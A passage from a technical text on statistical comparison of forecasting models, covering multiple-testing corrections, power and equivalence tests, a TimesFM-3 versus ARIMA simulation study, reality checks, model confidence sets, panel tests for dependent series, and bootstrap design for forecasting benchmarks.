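Holm's procedure keeps the probability of any false finding at or below 5%, however the tests depend on each other. Suppose $m_0$ of the $m$ null hypotheses are true. When the procedure first reaches a true one, it has rejected at most $m - m_0$ hypotheses, all of them false, so its threshold is at most $0.05/m_0$. It can therefore make a false finding only if at least one true null hypothesis has a p-value below $0.05/m_0$. The probability of this is at most 5%, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities.

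The original proof for the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure assumes independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, extended it to a form of positive dependence, in which a high test statistic on one series makes high values on the others more likely. This covers one-sided tests whose statistics are normally distributed and positively correlated. Comparisons with ARIMA are usually two-sided, and Benjamini and Yekutieli did not resolve the general case for two-sided tests.

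They also proved that dividing $q$ by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/m$ makes the procedure valid under any dependence among the tests. The divisor is 2.93 for ten tests and 5.88 for 200. With this correction, only the smallest p-value in the table would remain significant, so Holm's procedure finds more differences here and gives stronger protection.

The choice between controlling the family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate depends on the consequences of a false finding. Demšar prefers the family-wise rate when comparing algorithms, partly because using the false discovery rate requires the researcher to decide what share of false findings is acceptable. Benjamini and Hochberg argue that this share is the natural concern when an analyst makes separate decisions for many subgroups. A company that chooses a model for each product is in this position, since one wrong choice does not invalidate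 the others. However, the false discovery rate is an average over repeated studies, so a particular study may contain a larger share of false findings.

### Why undecided does not mean equal

A test limits the probability of declaring a difference when none exists, but not the probability of missing a real one. This is why Holm says that we make no "discovery" by accepting a null hypothesis.

Suppose the adaptive model is better on all 200 series, and its true gain on each equals one standard error of the estimate. The probability of a significant win on any one series is only about 17%, so the expected result is 34 wins, no losses and 166 undecided series, even though the model is better on all of them. The significant wins would also exaggerate its advantage. Only large estimates pass the test, so the average estimated gain on those 34 series would be about 2.5 times the true gain.

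Demšar gives an extreme example in which one algorithm is better than another on each of 1,000 independent datasets, but never significantly. Luck could explain any one of these results, but two equally good algorithms would produce 1,000 wins for the same side with probability 2⁻⁹⁹⁹. Demšar concludes that counting only significant wins makes a comparison less reliable, because it discards most of the evidence. The number of series without a significant difference doesn't show which model tended to do better on them.

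Treating a non-significant difference as equality can also lead to a contradiction. If A equals B and B equals C, then A must equal C, but A and C can differ significantly even when neither differs significantly from B. At the 10% level, Demšar found the original decision-tree program significantly worse than two of its tuned versions, while the remaining version did not differ significantly from any of the others. It cannot equal all of them, so the right conclusion is that the data were insufficient to show where it ranks.

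### The smallest difference a test can detect

To interpret a non-significant result, we need to know how large a gain the test could have found. Let $g$ be the true gain and $s$ the standard error of its estimate. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, the estimate is significantly positive if it exceeds $1.96s$. The estimate varies around $g$ with standard deviation $s$, so the probability of a significant win is

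$$P(\hat g > 1.96\,s) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g}{s} - 1.96\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative standard normal distribution. This probability is 80% when the expression in brackets is 0.84, which gives

$$g_{\min} = (1.96 + 0.84)\,s = 2.8\,s$$

The smallest detectable difference rises to about $3.24s$ for 90% power. An analyst who plans a test around the significance threshold of $1.96s$ will miss a true gain of that size half the time.

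For the 20 products, the standard error of the mean log relative error is $0.344/\sqrt{20} = 0.077$. The smallest detectable difference is 0.215 on the log scale, or a geometric mean relative error of 0.81. The test could therefore reliably detect only gains of about 19% or more, and this minimum is slightly higher if we allow for the small sample. The estimated gain was 12%, so the non-significant result is unsurprising.

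The company is interested in gains as small as 3%. Detecting a 3% gain with 80% power requires a standard error of 0.011. That would take about 1,000 products, assuming that they are independent and that the variation between products stays the same. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of independent products, so halving the smallest detectable difference takes four times as many.

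These calculations need an estimate of the standard error, preferably from earlier data. Some analysts instead calculate power after the test by assuming that the true gain equals the observed one. This adds no information beyond the p-value. For example, a p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives a calculated power of about 50%.

### Testing for practical equality

Showing that two models are practically equal requires a different test. The analyst first sets an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Here we use 2% in either direction. The analyst then runs two tests, one for whether the data rule out a gain of 2% or more and one for whether they rule out a loss of 2% or more. If both are significant at the 5% level, the models are practically equal. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between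 −2% and +2%.

| Estimated gain | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 0.2% to 1.8% | 0.3% to 1.7% | Significant, but practically nil |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | −0.9% to 1.5% | −0.7% to 1.3% | Not significant, and practically nil |
| 4% | 3% | −1.9% to 9.9% | −0.9% to 8.9% | Undecided |
| 5% | 1% | 3.0% to 7.0% | 3.4% to 6.6% | Significant, and large enough to matter |

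The 1% gain has a p-value of 0.012, so it would count as a significant win in the tally, yet it is too small to matter. The 4% gain, with a p-value of 0.18, might reflect a valuable improvement or none at all, and only more data can show which.

Showing that two models are practically equal takes at least as much data as showing that they differ. With a 2% margin and a true gain of zero, the equivalence test has an 80% chance of success only if the standard error is about 0.68% or less. Getting it that low would take about 2,500 products that vary as much as the company's 20. For those 20, the 90% interval runs from a 23% reduction in error to almost no change, so the company has shown neither that the models differ nor that they are practically equal.

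The company's protocol applies a similar idea in one direction when it keeps ARIMA if the whole interval lies below a 3% gain.

### TimesFM-3 against ARIMA in 36 settings

*Foundation or Formula?* shows how hard it can be to interpret a large tally. Ebrahim and colleagues simulated series from nine processes, each at four lengths, with 200 series per setting, for a total of 7,200. Every method forecast the next 12 values. The table shows TimesFM-3's mean error divided by automatic ARIMA's in each setting, so values below 1 favour TimesFM-3.

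| Process | 24 values | 48 values | 96 values | 200 values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Autoregression with a moving-average term | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.01 |
| ARIMA(1,1,1) with drift | 0.88 | 0.91 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 0.58 | 1.28 | 1.27 | 1.31 |
| Exponential smoothing with trend and season | 0.73 | 1.14 | 1.04 | 1.10 |
| Sudden jump in level | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.01 |
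| Growth that levels off | 1.05 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| Intermittent demand | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Autoregression with changing volatility | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The researchers froze the protocol on 8 September 2026, 22 minutes before their computer wrote the first forecast file. They kept the protocol in their own archive, and its first outside timestamp is from the following day, after the forecasts. Readers therefore have to trust the dates on the researchers' files to accept that the protocol came first. The researchers later logged 15 departures from the protocol.

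In each setting, they compared the two models with a paired signed-rank test on the 200 series. They planned tests for three horizon ranges and applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to all 108 tests against ARIMA. Over the full 12 steps, TimesFM-3 was significantly better in 11 settings and ARIMA in 9, and the difference was not significant in the other 16.

TimesFM-3 had the lower mean error in 22 of the 36 settings, so counting all wins, significant or not, would have favored it more. Its 11 significant wins include the four settings with intermittent demand, where its advantage depends on scoring a median forecast by absolute error. Without those four settings, ARIMA would lead by 9 significant wins to 7. ARIMA's wins came mainly on the two seasonal processes, with at least 48 observations.

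The smallest detectable difference was about 6% of ARIMA's error in the median setting and about 13% in the least precise one, where the standard error was 4.8%. The observed difference was smaller than 6% in roughly half of the settings. As the researchers point out, the 16 undecided settings therefore do not show that the models are equally accurate.

The size of a difference does not alone determine whether it is significant. On 24 values from the plain autoregression, TimesFM-3's error was 4.6% lower than ARIMA's, but the difference was not significant. On 200 values from the autoregression with a moving-average term, ARIMA's error was only 0.7% lower than TimesFM-3's, and the difference was significant.

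The tally also depends on the correction:

| Correction | TimesFM-3 better | ARIMA better | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 108 tests against ARIMA | 11 | 9 | 16 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, 180 tests against all five classical methods at the full horizon | 13 | 9 | 14 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, all 540 tests | 12 | 9 | 15 |
| Simultaneous confidence intervals for the 36 settings | 8 | 4 | 24 |

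The simultaneous intervals are about 1.9 times as wide as ordinary ones because they limit the probability that any of the 36 misses its true value. Pooling more tests gave TimesFM-3 two additional wins over ARIMA, because TimesFM-3 easily beat most of the other methods, which added many tiny p-values to the list. With 134 of 180 tests significant, the p-value threshold rose to 134/180 × 0.05 = 0.037. An analyst could exploit this by adding methods that are easy to beat, so the protocol should specify which tests to pool.

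### Scoring the undecided settings

A single percentage computed from a tally of wins, losses and undecided settings depends heavily on how you count the undecided ones. The table applies four counting rules to TimesFM-3's results against ARIMA and against the combination of three classical methods. TimesFM-3 beat the combination in 27 settings and lost to it in three.

| Undecided settings | Score against ARIMA | Score against the combination |
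|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 11/20 = 55% | 27/30 = 90% |
| Counted as half a win | 19/36 = 53% | 30/36 = 83% |
| Counted as wins for TimesFM-3 | 27/36 = 75% | 33/36 = 92% |
| Counted as wins for the opponent | 11/36 = 31% | 27/36 = 75% |

Failing to find a significant difference between two models doesn't prove they are equally accurate. If such results count as matches, someone promoting TimesFM-3 could say that it "matched or beat" ARIMA in 75% of the settings, but ARIMA also matched or beat TimesFM-3 in 69% (25 of 36). Both percentages would rise if the test had less data, because fewer differences would be significant.

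Dropping the undecided series hides how many there are. Suppose an adaptive model has a large gain on 20 of 200 series and no gain on the rest. Chance adds four or five significant wins and as many losses, so the model wins about 84% of the decided series although it helps on only 10% of all series. Counting undecided series as draws instead understates the model's advantage when small gains are common. The model would score only 58% in the example where it was better on all 200 series. It is better to report the numbers of wins, losses and undecided series, together with the estimated gains and their intervals.

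The same caution applies to the study's 1,000 M4 series, where TimesFM-3's narrow lead over ARIMA had an adjusted p-value of 0.27. Ebrahim and colleagues describe the two as tied, but they ran no equivalence test. If the series are independent, the 95% interval for the 52.6% win rate runs from 49.5% to 55.7%. This rules out a large majority of wins for either model, but it puts no limit on the difference in their average errors.

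The models differed most clearly in their worst results. TimesFM-3's error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method in any setting, while ARIMA's reached 2.22 times. Leaving out the two seasonal settings with only 24 observations reduces ARIMA's figure to 1.62. The researchers defined this measure after fixing the protocol, and none of their five original hypotheses held without qualification. Four other pretrained networks had worst ratios between 2.18 and 3.06, so the result does not extend to pretrained networks in general.

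### Searching over many versions of a model

Multiple testing also occurs when an analyst compares many versions of an adaptive model with ARIMA on the same data. Suppose there are 20 independent versions, and none is truly better or worse than ARIMA. In a two-sided test at the 5% level, each has a 2.5% chance of winning significantly. The probability that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.975^{20} = 0.40$$

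To reduce the chance that any of the 20 versions looks significantly better by luck to 2.5%, the best version would need a gain of about 3.0 standard errors instead of 1.96. This threshold is too strict if the versions make similar forecasts, because 20 near-copies give hardly more chances of a lucky result than one.

White's reality check, published in 2000, estimates the right threshold from the data. Its null hypothesis is that even the best version is no better than the benchmark. If $\bar\delta_k$ is version $k$'s mean loss differential over $n$ dates, the test statistic is

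$$V = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,\bar\delta_k$$

The analyst then resamples blocks of consecutive dates, using the same dates for every version. This keeps the correlation over time and between versions. For each resample, the analyst recalculates every mean, subtracts the original mean, and records the largest result:

$$V^* = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,(\bar\delta^*_k - \bar\delta_k)$$

The p-value is the share of resamples in which $V^*$ is at least as large as $V$. Suppose the best of 20 independent versions has a gain of 2.4%, with a standard error of 1% for each version. A test of that version alone gives a two-sided p-value of 0.016. Under the null hypothesis, the best of 20 would gain at least 2.4% about 15% of the time, so the reality check would give a p-value of about 0.15.

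A real advantage can pass this check. *Profitability of simple technical trading rules of Chinese stock exchange indexes* (2015) applies it to trading rules for the Shanghai and Shenzhen indices, and the best rules still outperformed buying and holding. In *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018), a comparison of forecasts for call centres, one benchmark was significantly worse than the best alternative at one step ahead but not at 28.

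The reality check loses power if the search includes bad versions. It subtracts each version's original mean from its resampled means, which treats every version as if it were exactly as good as the benchmark. *On the Size Control of the Hybrid Test for Predictive Ability* (2020) describes this as the least favourable case. Suppose we add ten independent versions that forecast very badly, each with a standard error of 3%. In the resamples, their noise alone often exceeds 2.4%, so the p-value rises from 0.15 to about 0.92 even though the best version has not changed.

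Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability corrects this in two steps. It divides each gain by its standard error, which would bring the p-value down to about 0.22. It also stops treating clearly inferior versions as equal to the benchmark, so they hardly affect the threshold, and the p-value returns to about 0.15. A significant result shows only that at least one version beats the benchmark. *Profitability of simple stationary technical trading rules with high-frequency data* (2017) describes a stepwise extension that identifies which ones. The extension removes the version that passed and repeats the test on the rest until no more are significant.

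All these tests require a complete list of the versions tried. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) points out that researchers often cannot provide one, because they choose each new version in response to earlier results. If the company has not logged every attempt, it is safer to choose one version and test it on new months.

### The model confidence set

The model confidence set identifies which models could still be the best, without requiring a benchmark. The procedure starts with all the models and tests whether their expected losses are equal. *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* (2025) describes two ways to do this, comparing each model either with the average of all the models or with every other model separately. If the test rejects equality, the procedure removes the model with the worst result and repeats the test on the rest until it no longer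 rejects equality. At the 95% level, the remaining set should contain the best model in at least 95% of repeated studies.

If ARIMA is not in the final model confidence set, we have evidence that some other model is better. If it remains, the data have not ruled it out as the best. The set can be large because the test has little power, so its members are not necessarily equally good. *The Model Confidence Set package for R* (2014) suggests combining their forecasts, which avoids choosing a winner from inconclusive data.

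*A New Perspective of the Meese-Rogoff Puzzle* (2025) shows why the confidence set is more informative than a ranking. The study forecasts exchange rates with models that can switch between regimes. In forecasts one month ahead, seven of these models took the top seven places on all three accuracy measures, and they are described in the paper as dominating all the others. Yet two random-walk benchmarks, ranked eighth at best, remained in the 95% confidence set. The test therefore could not rule out that a random walk is just as good as the adaptive models, even though the ranking suggests that they clearly win.

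Repeated testing creates a similar problem even with a single model. The company's protocol is to extend the test if the first result is inconclusive. If an analyst runs an ordinary 5% test after each of five equal batches of data and stops at the first significant result, the chance of a false finding is about 14%. *Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) develops a version of the confidence set for comparisons that continue as new data arrive, and it allows the best model to change over time. With a simpler test, the company should decide in advance how many times it will look at the results and use a stricter threshold each time.

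## Series that rise and fall together

The sign test, the signed-rank test and the t-test on log relative errors all assume that the series are independent. This assumption fails when, for example, one heat wave determines which model forecasts better for many products. Under such cross-sectional dependence, the loss differentials on different series move together in the same period.

A shared shock makes the loss differentials dependent across series when the two models respond to it differently. This can happen in the months after a recession starts, when the adaptive model has adjusted on most series and ARIMA has not. If instead both models forecast 100 and a strike cuts sales to 60, both have an absolute error of 40 and the loss differential is zero. Comparisons between a model that adapts quickly and one that adapts slowly are probably more prone to this dependence than most.

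### The effective number of series

Let the loss differentials of $N$ series each have variance $\sigma^2$, and let any two of them have correlation $r$. The variance of their average contains $N$ variances and $N(N-1)$ covariances:

$$\text{Var}(\bar\delta) = \frac{1}{N^2}\big[N\sigma^2 + N(N-1)\,r\sigma^2\big] = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\big[1+(N-1)\,r\big]$$

For independent series it would be $\sigma^2/N$. The $N$ series therefore determine the average only as precisely as a smaller number of independent ones would:

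$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,r}$$

With 200 series and a correlation of 0.05, the effective number is 200/10.95, or about 18. A correlation of 0.05 is too weak to notice in a plot of two series, and it can arise if shared shocks account for only 5% of the variance of each differential. But averaging over more series shrinks only the other 95%, so the effective number cannot exceed $1/r$, which is 20 here. If the variances are equal, the formula still holds when correlations differ from pair to pair, with their average as $r$.

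The table shows the effective number for several cases. The percentage in brackets is how often a test at the 5% level that assumes independence would find a significant difference between two equally good models.

| Correlation | 20 series | 200 series | 2,000 series |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16.8 (7%) | 66.9 (26%) | 95.3 (67%) |
| 0.05 | 10.3 (16%) | 18.3 (55%) | 19.8 (85%) |
| 0.20 | 4.2 (37%) | 4.9 (76%) | 5.0 (92%) |

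Adding series makes such a test less reliable, because its standard error keeps shrinking while the true uncertainty hardly changes.

Suppose the adaptive model wins on 120 of 200 series. The sign test divides the 20 wins above the expected 100 by a standard deviation of $\sqrt{50} = 7.07$, which gives a z-value of 2.83 and a p-value of 0.005. If the wins on any two series have a correlation of 0.05, the true standard deviation is $\sqrt{10.95} = 3.31$ times as large, so the z-value falls to 0.85 and the p-value rises to 0.39. The correlation between wins is usually lower than the correlation between loss differentials. If the differentials are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a correlation of 0.05, the correlation between wins is about 0.032 and the z-value would be 1.04.

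An analyst can estimate the average pairwise correlation without calculating all 19,900 correlations. Suppose a typical series' differential has a standard deviation of 10 units over time. If the 200 series were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of 10/√200 = 0.71. If the averages for each period actually have a standard deviation of 2.34, their variance is 10.95 times what it would be under independence, so $r$ is (10.95 − 1)/(200 − 1) = 0.05. This estimate is rough when there are few periods.

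### Testing one average per period

Qu, Timmermann and Zhu (2023), in *Comparing Forecasting Performance with Panel Data*, describe a test that does not need an estimate of $r$. It extends the Diebold–Mariano test to a panel, meaning data on many series over many periods. The analyst first averages the loss differentials over all series in each period,

$$\bar\delta_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\delta_{i,t}$$

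and then applies the ordinary test to this one series of averages:

$$J = \frac{\bar\delta}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/T}}$$

Here $T$ is the number of test periods, $\bar\delta$ is the mean of the $T$ averages and $\hat\omega^2$ is their estimated long-run variance.

The test allows any pattern of dependence between the series, because the variance of $\bar\delta_t$ includes every covariance between them. These covariances might come from a national recession, a regional strike or two products that compete for the same customers. If many series rise and fall together, the averages fluctuate more and the standard error grows.

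This method needs enough periods because each period counts as one observation, so a test of 2,000 products over 12 months has only 12. Any dependence between periods must also fade as they get further apart. In the macroeconomic test by Ebrahim and colleagues, all 101 series shared one forecast origin, so the method cannot show whether ARIMA has a lasting advantage or a run of events happened to suit it.

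The company with 20 products has eight quarters of forecasts that do not overlap. To put the products on a common scale, we divide each product's loss differentials by ARIMA's average error on that product. Suppose the averages over the 20 products are as follows:

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2.1% | 30.4% | 3.6% | −4.2% |
| 2025 | 5.3% | 21.7% | −1.9% | 10.6% |

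The values for the eight periods have a mean of 8.45%, which is one minus the arithmetic mean of the 20 relative errors. Their standard deviation is 11.97%, so the standard error is 11.97/√8 = 4.23% and the test statistic is 2.00. With so few periods, the t distribution with seven degrees of freedom is safer than the normal distribution, and it gives a critical value of 2.36 and a p-value of 0.086.

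Suppose a single product's scaled differential has a standard deviation of 40% from quarter to quarter. An analyst who treated the 160 product-quarters as independent would calculate a standard error of 40/√160 = 3.16% and a p-value of 0.008. The true variance of the mean is (4.23/3.16)² = 1.79 times the variance this analyst would calculate, which corresponds to an average correlation between products of about 0.04. The 20 products therefore provide about as much information as 11 independent ones.

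*Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* derives the same panel test and justifies the t distribution with $T-1$ degrees of freedom for short test periods, provided the differentials are not autocorrelated. When the series share shocks, the theory also requires normally distributed errors. In simulations with ten periods and heavier-tailed errors, the test at a nominal 5% level rejected a true null hypothesis in 3.6% to 5.3% of runs with t critical values, and in 8.1% to 10.5% with normal critical values.

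### Blocks of time and flipped signs

With monthly forecasts, neighbouring periods are often correlated, and the long-run variance is hard to estimate from a short record. Qu and colleagues also describe two tests that avoid estimating it. The analyst divides the test period into $K$ blocks and averages the differentials in each block across all series and dates. The time-block t-test is an ordinary t-test on these $K$ averages, with $K-1$ degrees of freedom.

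The test assumes that the block averages are approximately normal and independent. Longer blocks make both assumptions more plausible, because each average covers more dates and a smaller share of them is close to a neighbouring block. The test remains valid when the blocks have different variances, for example because one includes a turbulent year, but it can become conservative. At the 5% level, two blocks are enough in theory, but the critical value is then 12.7.

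For the 20 products, four half-year blocks average 16.25%, −0.30%, 13.50% and 4.35%. The mean is again 8.45%, with a standard error of 3.87% and a statistic of 2.18. With three degrees of freedom, the critical value is 3.18 and the p-value is 0.12.

The sign-flipping test assumes instead that, if the models are equally good, a block average of any given size is as likely to be positive as negative. This holds for independent normal averages with a mean of zero. The analyst lists all $2^K$ ways of assigning signs to the $K$ block averages and counts how many give a total at least as far from zero as the observed one. With each of the eight quarters as a block, there are 256 combinations. The observed total is 67.6, and 20 combinations give totals at least that far from zero, so the p-value is 20/256 = 0.078.

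With few blocks, it matters whether the count includes ties. Qu and colleagues count only totals strictly larger than the real one, which leaves out the real combination and its mirror image. In the example, this lowers the p-value only to 0.070. But with three blocks that all have the same sign, no other combination can give a larger total, so the p-value is exactly zero, even though two equally good models would produce such blocks one time in four.

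This affects their comparison of the International Monetary Fund's forecasts of next-year GDP growth with those of a simple autoregression for each country, re-estimated every year. The table shows the p-values for 1995 to 2019, with the IMF ahead in both columns.

| Test | Spring forecasts | Autumn forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Panel Diebold–Mariano | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Time-block t-test, one-year blocks | 0.18 | 0.05 |
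| Sign-flipping, one-year blocks | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Sign-flipping, three blocks | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The three blocks are the years before, during and after the global financial crisis. Qu and colleagues call the last row very strong evidence for the IMF and suggest that grouping years by economic conditions adds power. If ties count, both p-values in that row become 0.25. The case for the autumn forecasts still holds because the other tests support it, but the case for the spring forecasts does not. When ties count, this test needs at least six blocks to be significant at the 5% level.

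### How the tests perform on simulated data

Qu and colleagues simulated forecasts from two equally accurate models and counted how often each test wrongly detected a difference at a nominal 5% significance level. They used 1,000 runs per setting, with 10 to 100 series and 50 to 1,000 periods. The table shows the lowest and highest rates for each type of shock, across the settings where the errors had moderate or no autocorrelation.

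| Shocks in the simulated data | Test assuming independent series | Panel Diebold–Mariano | Time-block t-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for every series | 6–11% | 6–12% | 4–7% |
| Shared within groups of series | 32–74% | 6–12% | 4–6% |
| Shared within groups and by all series | 64–85% | 6–11% | 3–6% |
| The same, with identical shocks to both models | 5–11% | 5–11% | 4–7% |
| Shared by all series, added directly to the loss differentials | 45–81% | 4–7% | 4–7% |

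A longer test does not correct the mistake of assuming independence. With 100 series in five groups, the false rejection rate was 74% over 50 periods and still 70% over 1,000. Over 50 periods, the rate rose from 49% with 50 series to 74% with 100. The row with identical shocks confirms that assuming independence does little harm when the forecast errors are dependent but the shocks affect both models equally. The shocks then largely cancel out of the loss differentials.

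The panel test rejected in more than 10% of runs only when there were 50 or 100 periods and the errors were autocorrelated. Stronger autocorrelation is a problem for every method. With 50 periods and highly persistent errors, the panel test rejected in 25–28% of runs. The time-block t-test rejected in 11–12% with ten blocks of five periods and 6–7% with five blocks of ten. A few long blocks are therefore safer than many short ones when one model tends to stay ahead for months.

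Simulations in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* give similar results. When shocks were common to all series, a test that assumes independence rejected a true null hypothesis in 43–82% of runs. Another version allows for dependence that weakens with the distance between series, for example between neighbouring countries. It still rejected the true null in 25–59% of runs, because a common shock does not fade with distance. The panel Diebold–Mariano test rejected it in 5–8% of runs once there were at least 30 periods.

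The panel test allows for every kind of dependence between series, so it has somewhat less power when only neighbouring series are dependent. With ten series and 100 periods, it detected a real difference in 63.5% of such runs, compared with 70.8% for the test that used the correct distances.

A t-test on the averages of groups of series, such as regions, is valid only if the groups are independent. When Qu and colleagues simulated shocks that reached every group but affected the two models' forecast errors differently, the test wrongly rejected the null hypothesis in 14–30% of runs. With common shocks added directly to the loss differentials, the rate was 53–83%. Removing the estimated correlation between groups before testing lowered both rates to 3–7%. Even then, the t-test can miss differences between the models if one is better on half of the series and worse on the other half, because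 the differences cancel out in the average. *Equal Predictive Ability Tests Based on Panel Data* offers a joint test of the groups for this case, which would suit a company willing to use different models for different product lines.

Allowing for dependence does not always change the conclusion, because a larger standard error matters only when one method appears more accurate than the other. The same study compares growth forecasts from the OECD and the IMF for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016. The loss differentials clearly had common shocks, including one around the 2009 crisis. But the average difference in squared error was only 0.009, and it was not significant either way, with a test statistic of 0.06 assuming independence and 0.04 allowing for dependence.

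### What a bootstrap treats as random

Bootstrapping can also give a confidence interval, but the result depends on what the analyst resamples. If the analyst resamples products, every resample covers the same eight quarters. A heat wave that favoured the adaptive model is in all of them, so the interval doesn't account for how the models might compare in a cooler summer.

| Units redrawn | What stays fixed | Question the interval answers |
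|---|---|---|
| Single series | The dates | Would the gain hold for other series like these over the same dates? |
| Whole datasets or other clusters | The dates, and the series within each cluster | Would it hold for other datasets like these over the same dates? |
| Blocks of dates, with all series kept together | The series | Would it hold for these series in other periods? |
| Series and blocks of dates | Neither | Would it hold for other series in other periods? |

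Resampling whole clusters matters when series come in related groups. If a retailer sells each drink in ten package sizes, resampling individual products treats the ten sizes as separate evidence, while resampling by drink keeps them together. Resampling by drink still assumes that different drinks are independent, so it does not account for a shock that affects all of them.

We can compare these choices for the 20 products without running a bootstrap. The relative errors have a standard deviation of 22%, so the standard error from varying the products is 22/√20 = 4.92%. From varying the quarters it is 4.23%, as before. Noise specific to one product in one quarter enters both figures, so for new products in new quarters we add the two variances and subtract the part counted twice:

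$$\sqrt{4.92^2 + 4.23^2 - 3.16^2} = 5.67\%$$

The mean gain of 8.45% is 2.0 standard errors above zero if the conclusion covers only the company's current products, but 1.5 if it also covers the products the company will add next year.

### The 100 tasks of fev-bench

Shchur and colleagues bootstrap whole forecasting tasks. Their 100 tasks come from 96 datasets in seven domains, such as energy, retail and health. For each task, they compute one error per model, averaged over the task's series and forecast origins. A task contains from one to 30,490 series, but every task counts equally.

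Each comparison uses the same redrawn tasks for both models. A difficult task then raises both errors, and much of its effect cancels in the difference between them. Separate intervals for each model's average score would not account for this cancellation and could overlap even when one model is consistently better, so intervals are reported only for pairs of models.

The table shows how much four pretrained networks reduced error relative to automatic ARIMA and to an ensemble of simple statistical methods. These figures follow from the published skill scores, assuming no relative error reached the clipping limits. TimesFM-2.5 is a predecessor of TimesFM-3, and TiRex is a smaller network from another developer.

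| Model | Point forecasts: gain over ARIMA | Point forecasts: gain over ensemble | Probabilistic forecasts: gain over ARIMA | Probabilistic forecasts: gain over ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 27% | 23% | 33% | 34% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 21% | 17% | 27% | 27% |
| TiRex | 21% | 16% | 27% | 28% |
| Chronos-Bolt | 17% | 12% | 22% | 23% |

Chronos-2 significantly outperforms the other models on probabilistic forecasts, based on the bootstrap intervals, while TiRex and TimesFM-2.5 are too close to rank against each other.

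The gains over ARIMA are much larger than TimesFM-3's 1% gain on the M4 series. The type of data may explain much of the difference, as only eight of the 100 tasks use monthly data. The benchmark's settings also put ARIMA at a disadvantage on some tasks. To save time, Shchur and colleagues gave the statistical methods only the last 1,000 observations and limited the seasonal period to 200 steps. A day has 288 five-minute steps, so ARIMA could not fit a daily cycle in the 13 tasks with data at one-minute or five-minute intervals. ARIMA also ran out of time on four tasks. Covariates account for part of Chronos-2's lead. On the 42 tasks with covariates that change over time, its skill score was 47.0% with them and 40.9% without.

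The bootstrap treats the 100 tasks as independent, but many share a source. Fifteen come from one collection of cloud-computing metrics, six from UK COVID-19 data, and four from the same eight electricity series in Texas at hourly, daily, weekly and monthly frequency. Grouping the published list by source leaves about 38 sources. For clusters of different sizes $m_g$, with correlation $r$ inside each cluster and none between clusters, the effective number of tasks is

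$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + r\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_g m_g^2 - 1\right)}$$

The squared cluster sizes in this grouping add up to 490, so the denominator is $1 + 3.9r$. If relative errors from the same source had a correlation of 0.5, the 100 tasks would carry about as much information as 34 independent ones, and the intervals should be about 1.7 times as wide. That would probably not cast doubt on a 27% gain, but it could matter for differences of a few percent between the leading networks.

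Shchur and colleagues checked whether the most common types of task drive the ranking. Giving every domain or every frequency group equal weight barely changed the order of the models. But weighting the frequency groups equally reduced Chronos-2's gain over the statistical ensemble in probabilistic forecasts from 34% to 27%, because it gave more weight to monthly, quarterly and yearly data, on which the ensemble does relatively well.

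### When one dataset supplies several test cases

GIFT-Eval, another public benchmark, has 97 test cases drawn from 55 combinations of dataset and frequency. Of these combinations, 34 have one case each, and the other 21 have three, with short, medium and long horizons. A network that forecasts a dataset well at one horizon will often do well at the others. If the three results for each of those 21 combinations were perfectly correlated, the 97 cases would give about as much information as 42 independent ones, and correct intervals would be about 1.5 times as wide as those from resampling cases individually.

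*Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (Wen, Gifford and colleagues, 2026) therefore resamples whole combinations of dataset and frequency, keeping all the horizons of each combination together. It resamples combinations with one horizon separately from those with three, so that every resample has the same mix as the benchmark. The paper uses 10,000 resamples to compare its own standard network with three leading pretrained ones. The table gives the ratio of the average errors with its 95% interval, and a ratio below 1 means that the paper's own network has the lower average error.

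| Compared with | Point forecasts | Probabilistic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.013 (0.987–1.041) | 0.995 (0.965–1.022) |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.003 (0.977–1.032) | 0.985 (0.958–1.012) |
| Timer-S1 | 1.020 (0.982–1.062) | 0.995 (0.963–1.031) |

All six intervals include 1, so the data do not show which network is better, but they do limit how much the networks can differ. In point forecasts, the new network's error is between about 1% lower and about 4% higher than that of Chronos-2. The standard error of this comparison is about 1.4%, so the smallest detectable difference is about 4%, even with 97 cases.

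Similar models are easier to compare precisely because they tend to do well and badly on the same cases. On the TIME benchmark, a version of the network trained on more data had an error 1.4% lower than the original's, a ratio of 0.986 with an interval of 0.975 to 0.995. The same version's error ratio against Timer-S1 was 0.943, with a much wider interval of 0.905 to 0.975.

These intervals leave out some sources of variation. Wen and colleagues group all horizons of a dataset into one cluster, but they treat its hourly and daily versions as separate clusters, although both contain the same events. They also keep the test dates fixed and train each version of their network only once, so the intervals do not measure how much the result would change in another year or with a retrained network.

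## When a few series supply most of the gain

The geometric mean of the 20 relative errors is 0.876, a 12% reduction in error. Without the products at 0.30, 0.42 and 0.55, it is 1.001, so the adaptive model is on average no better than ARIMA on the other 17 products. The company has to find out what produced the three large gains and whether similar gains will occur again.

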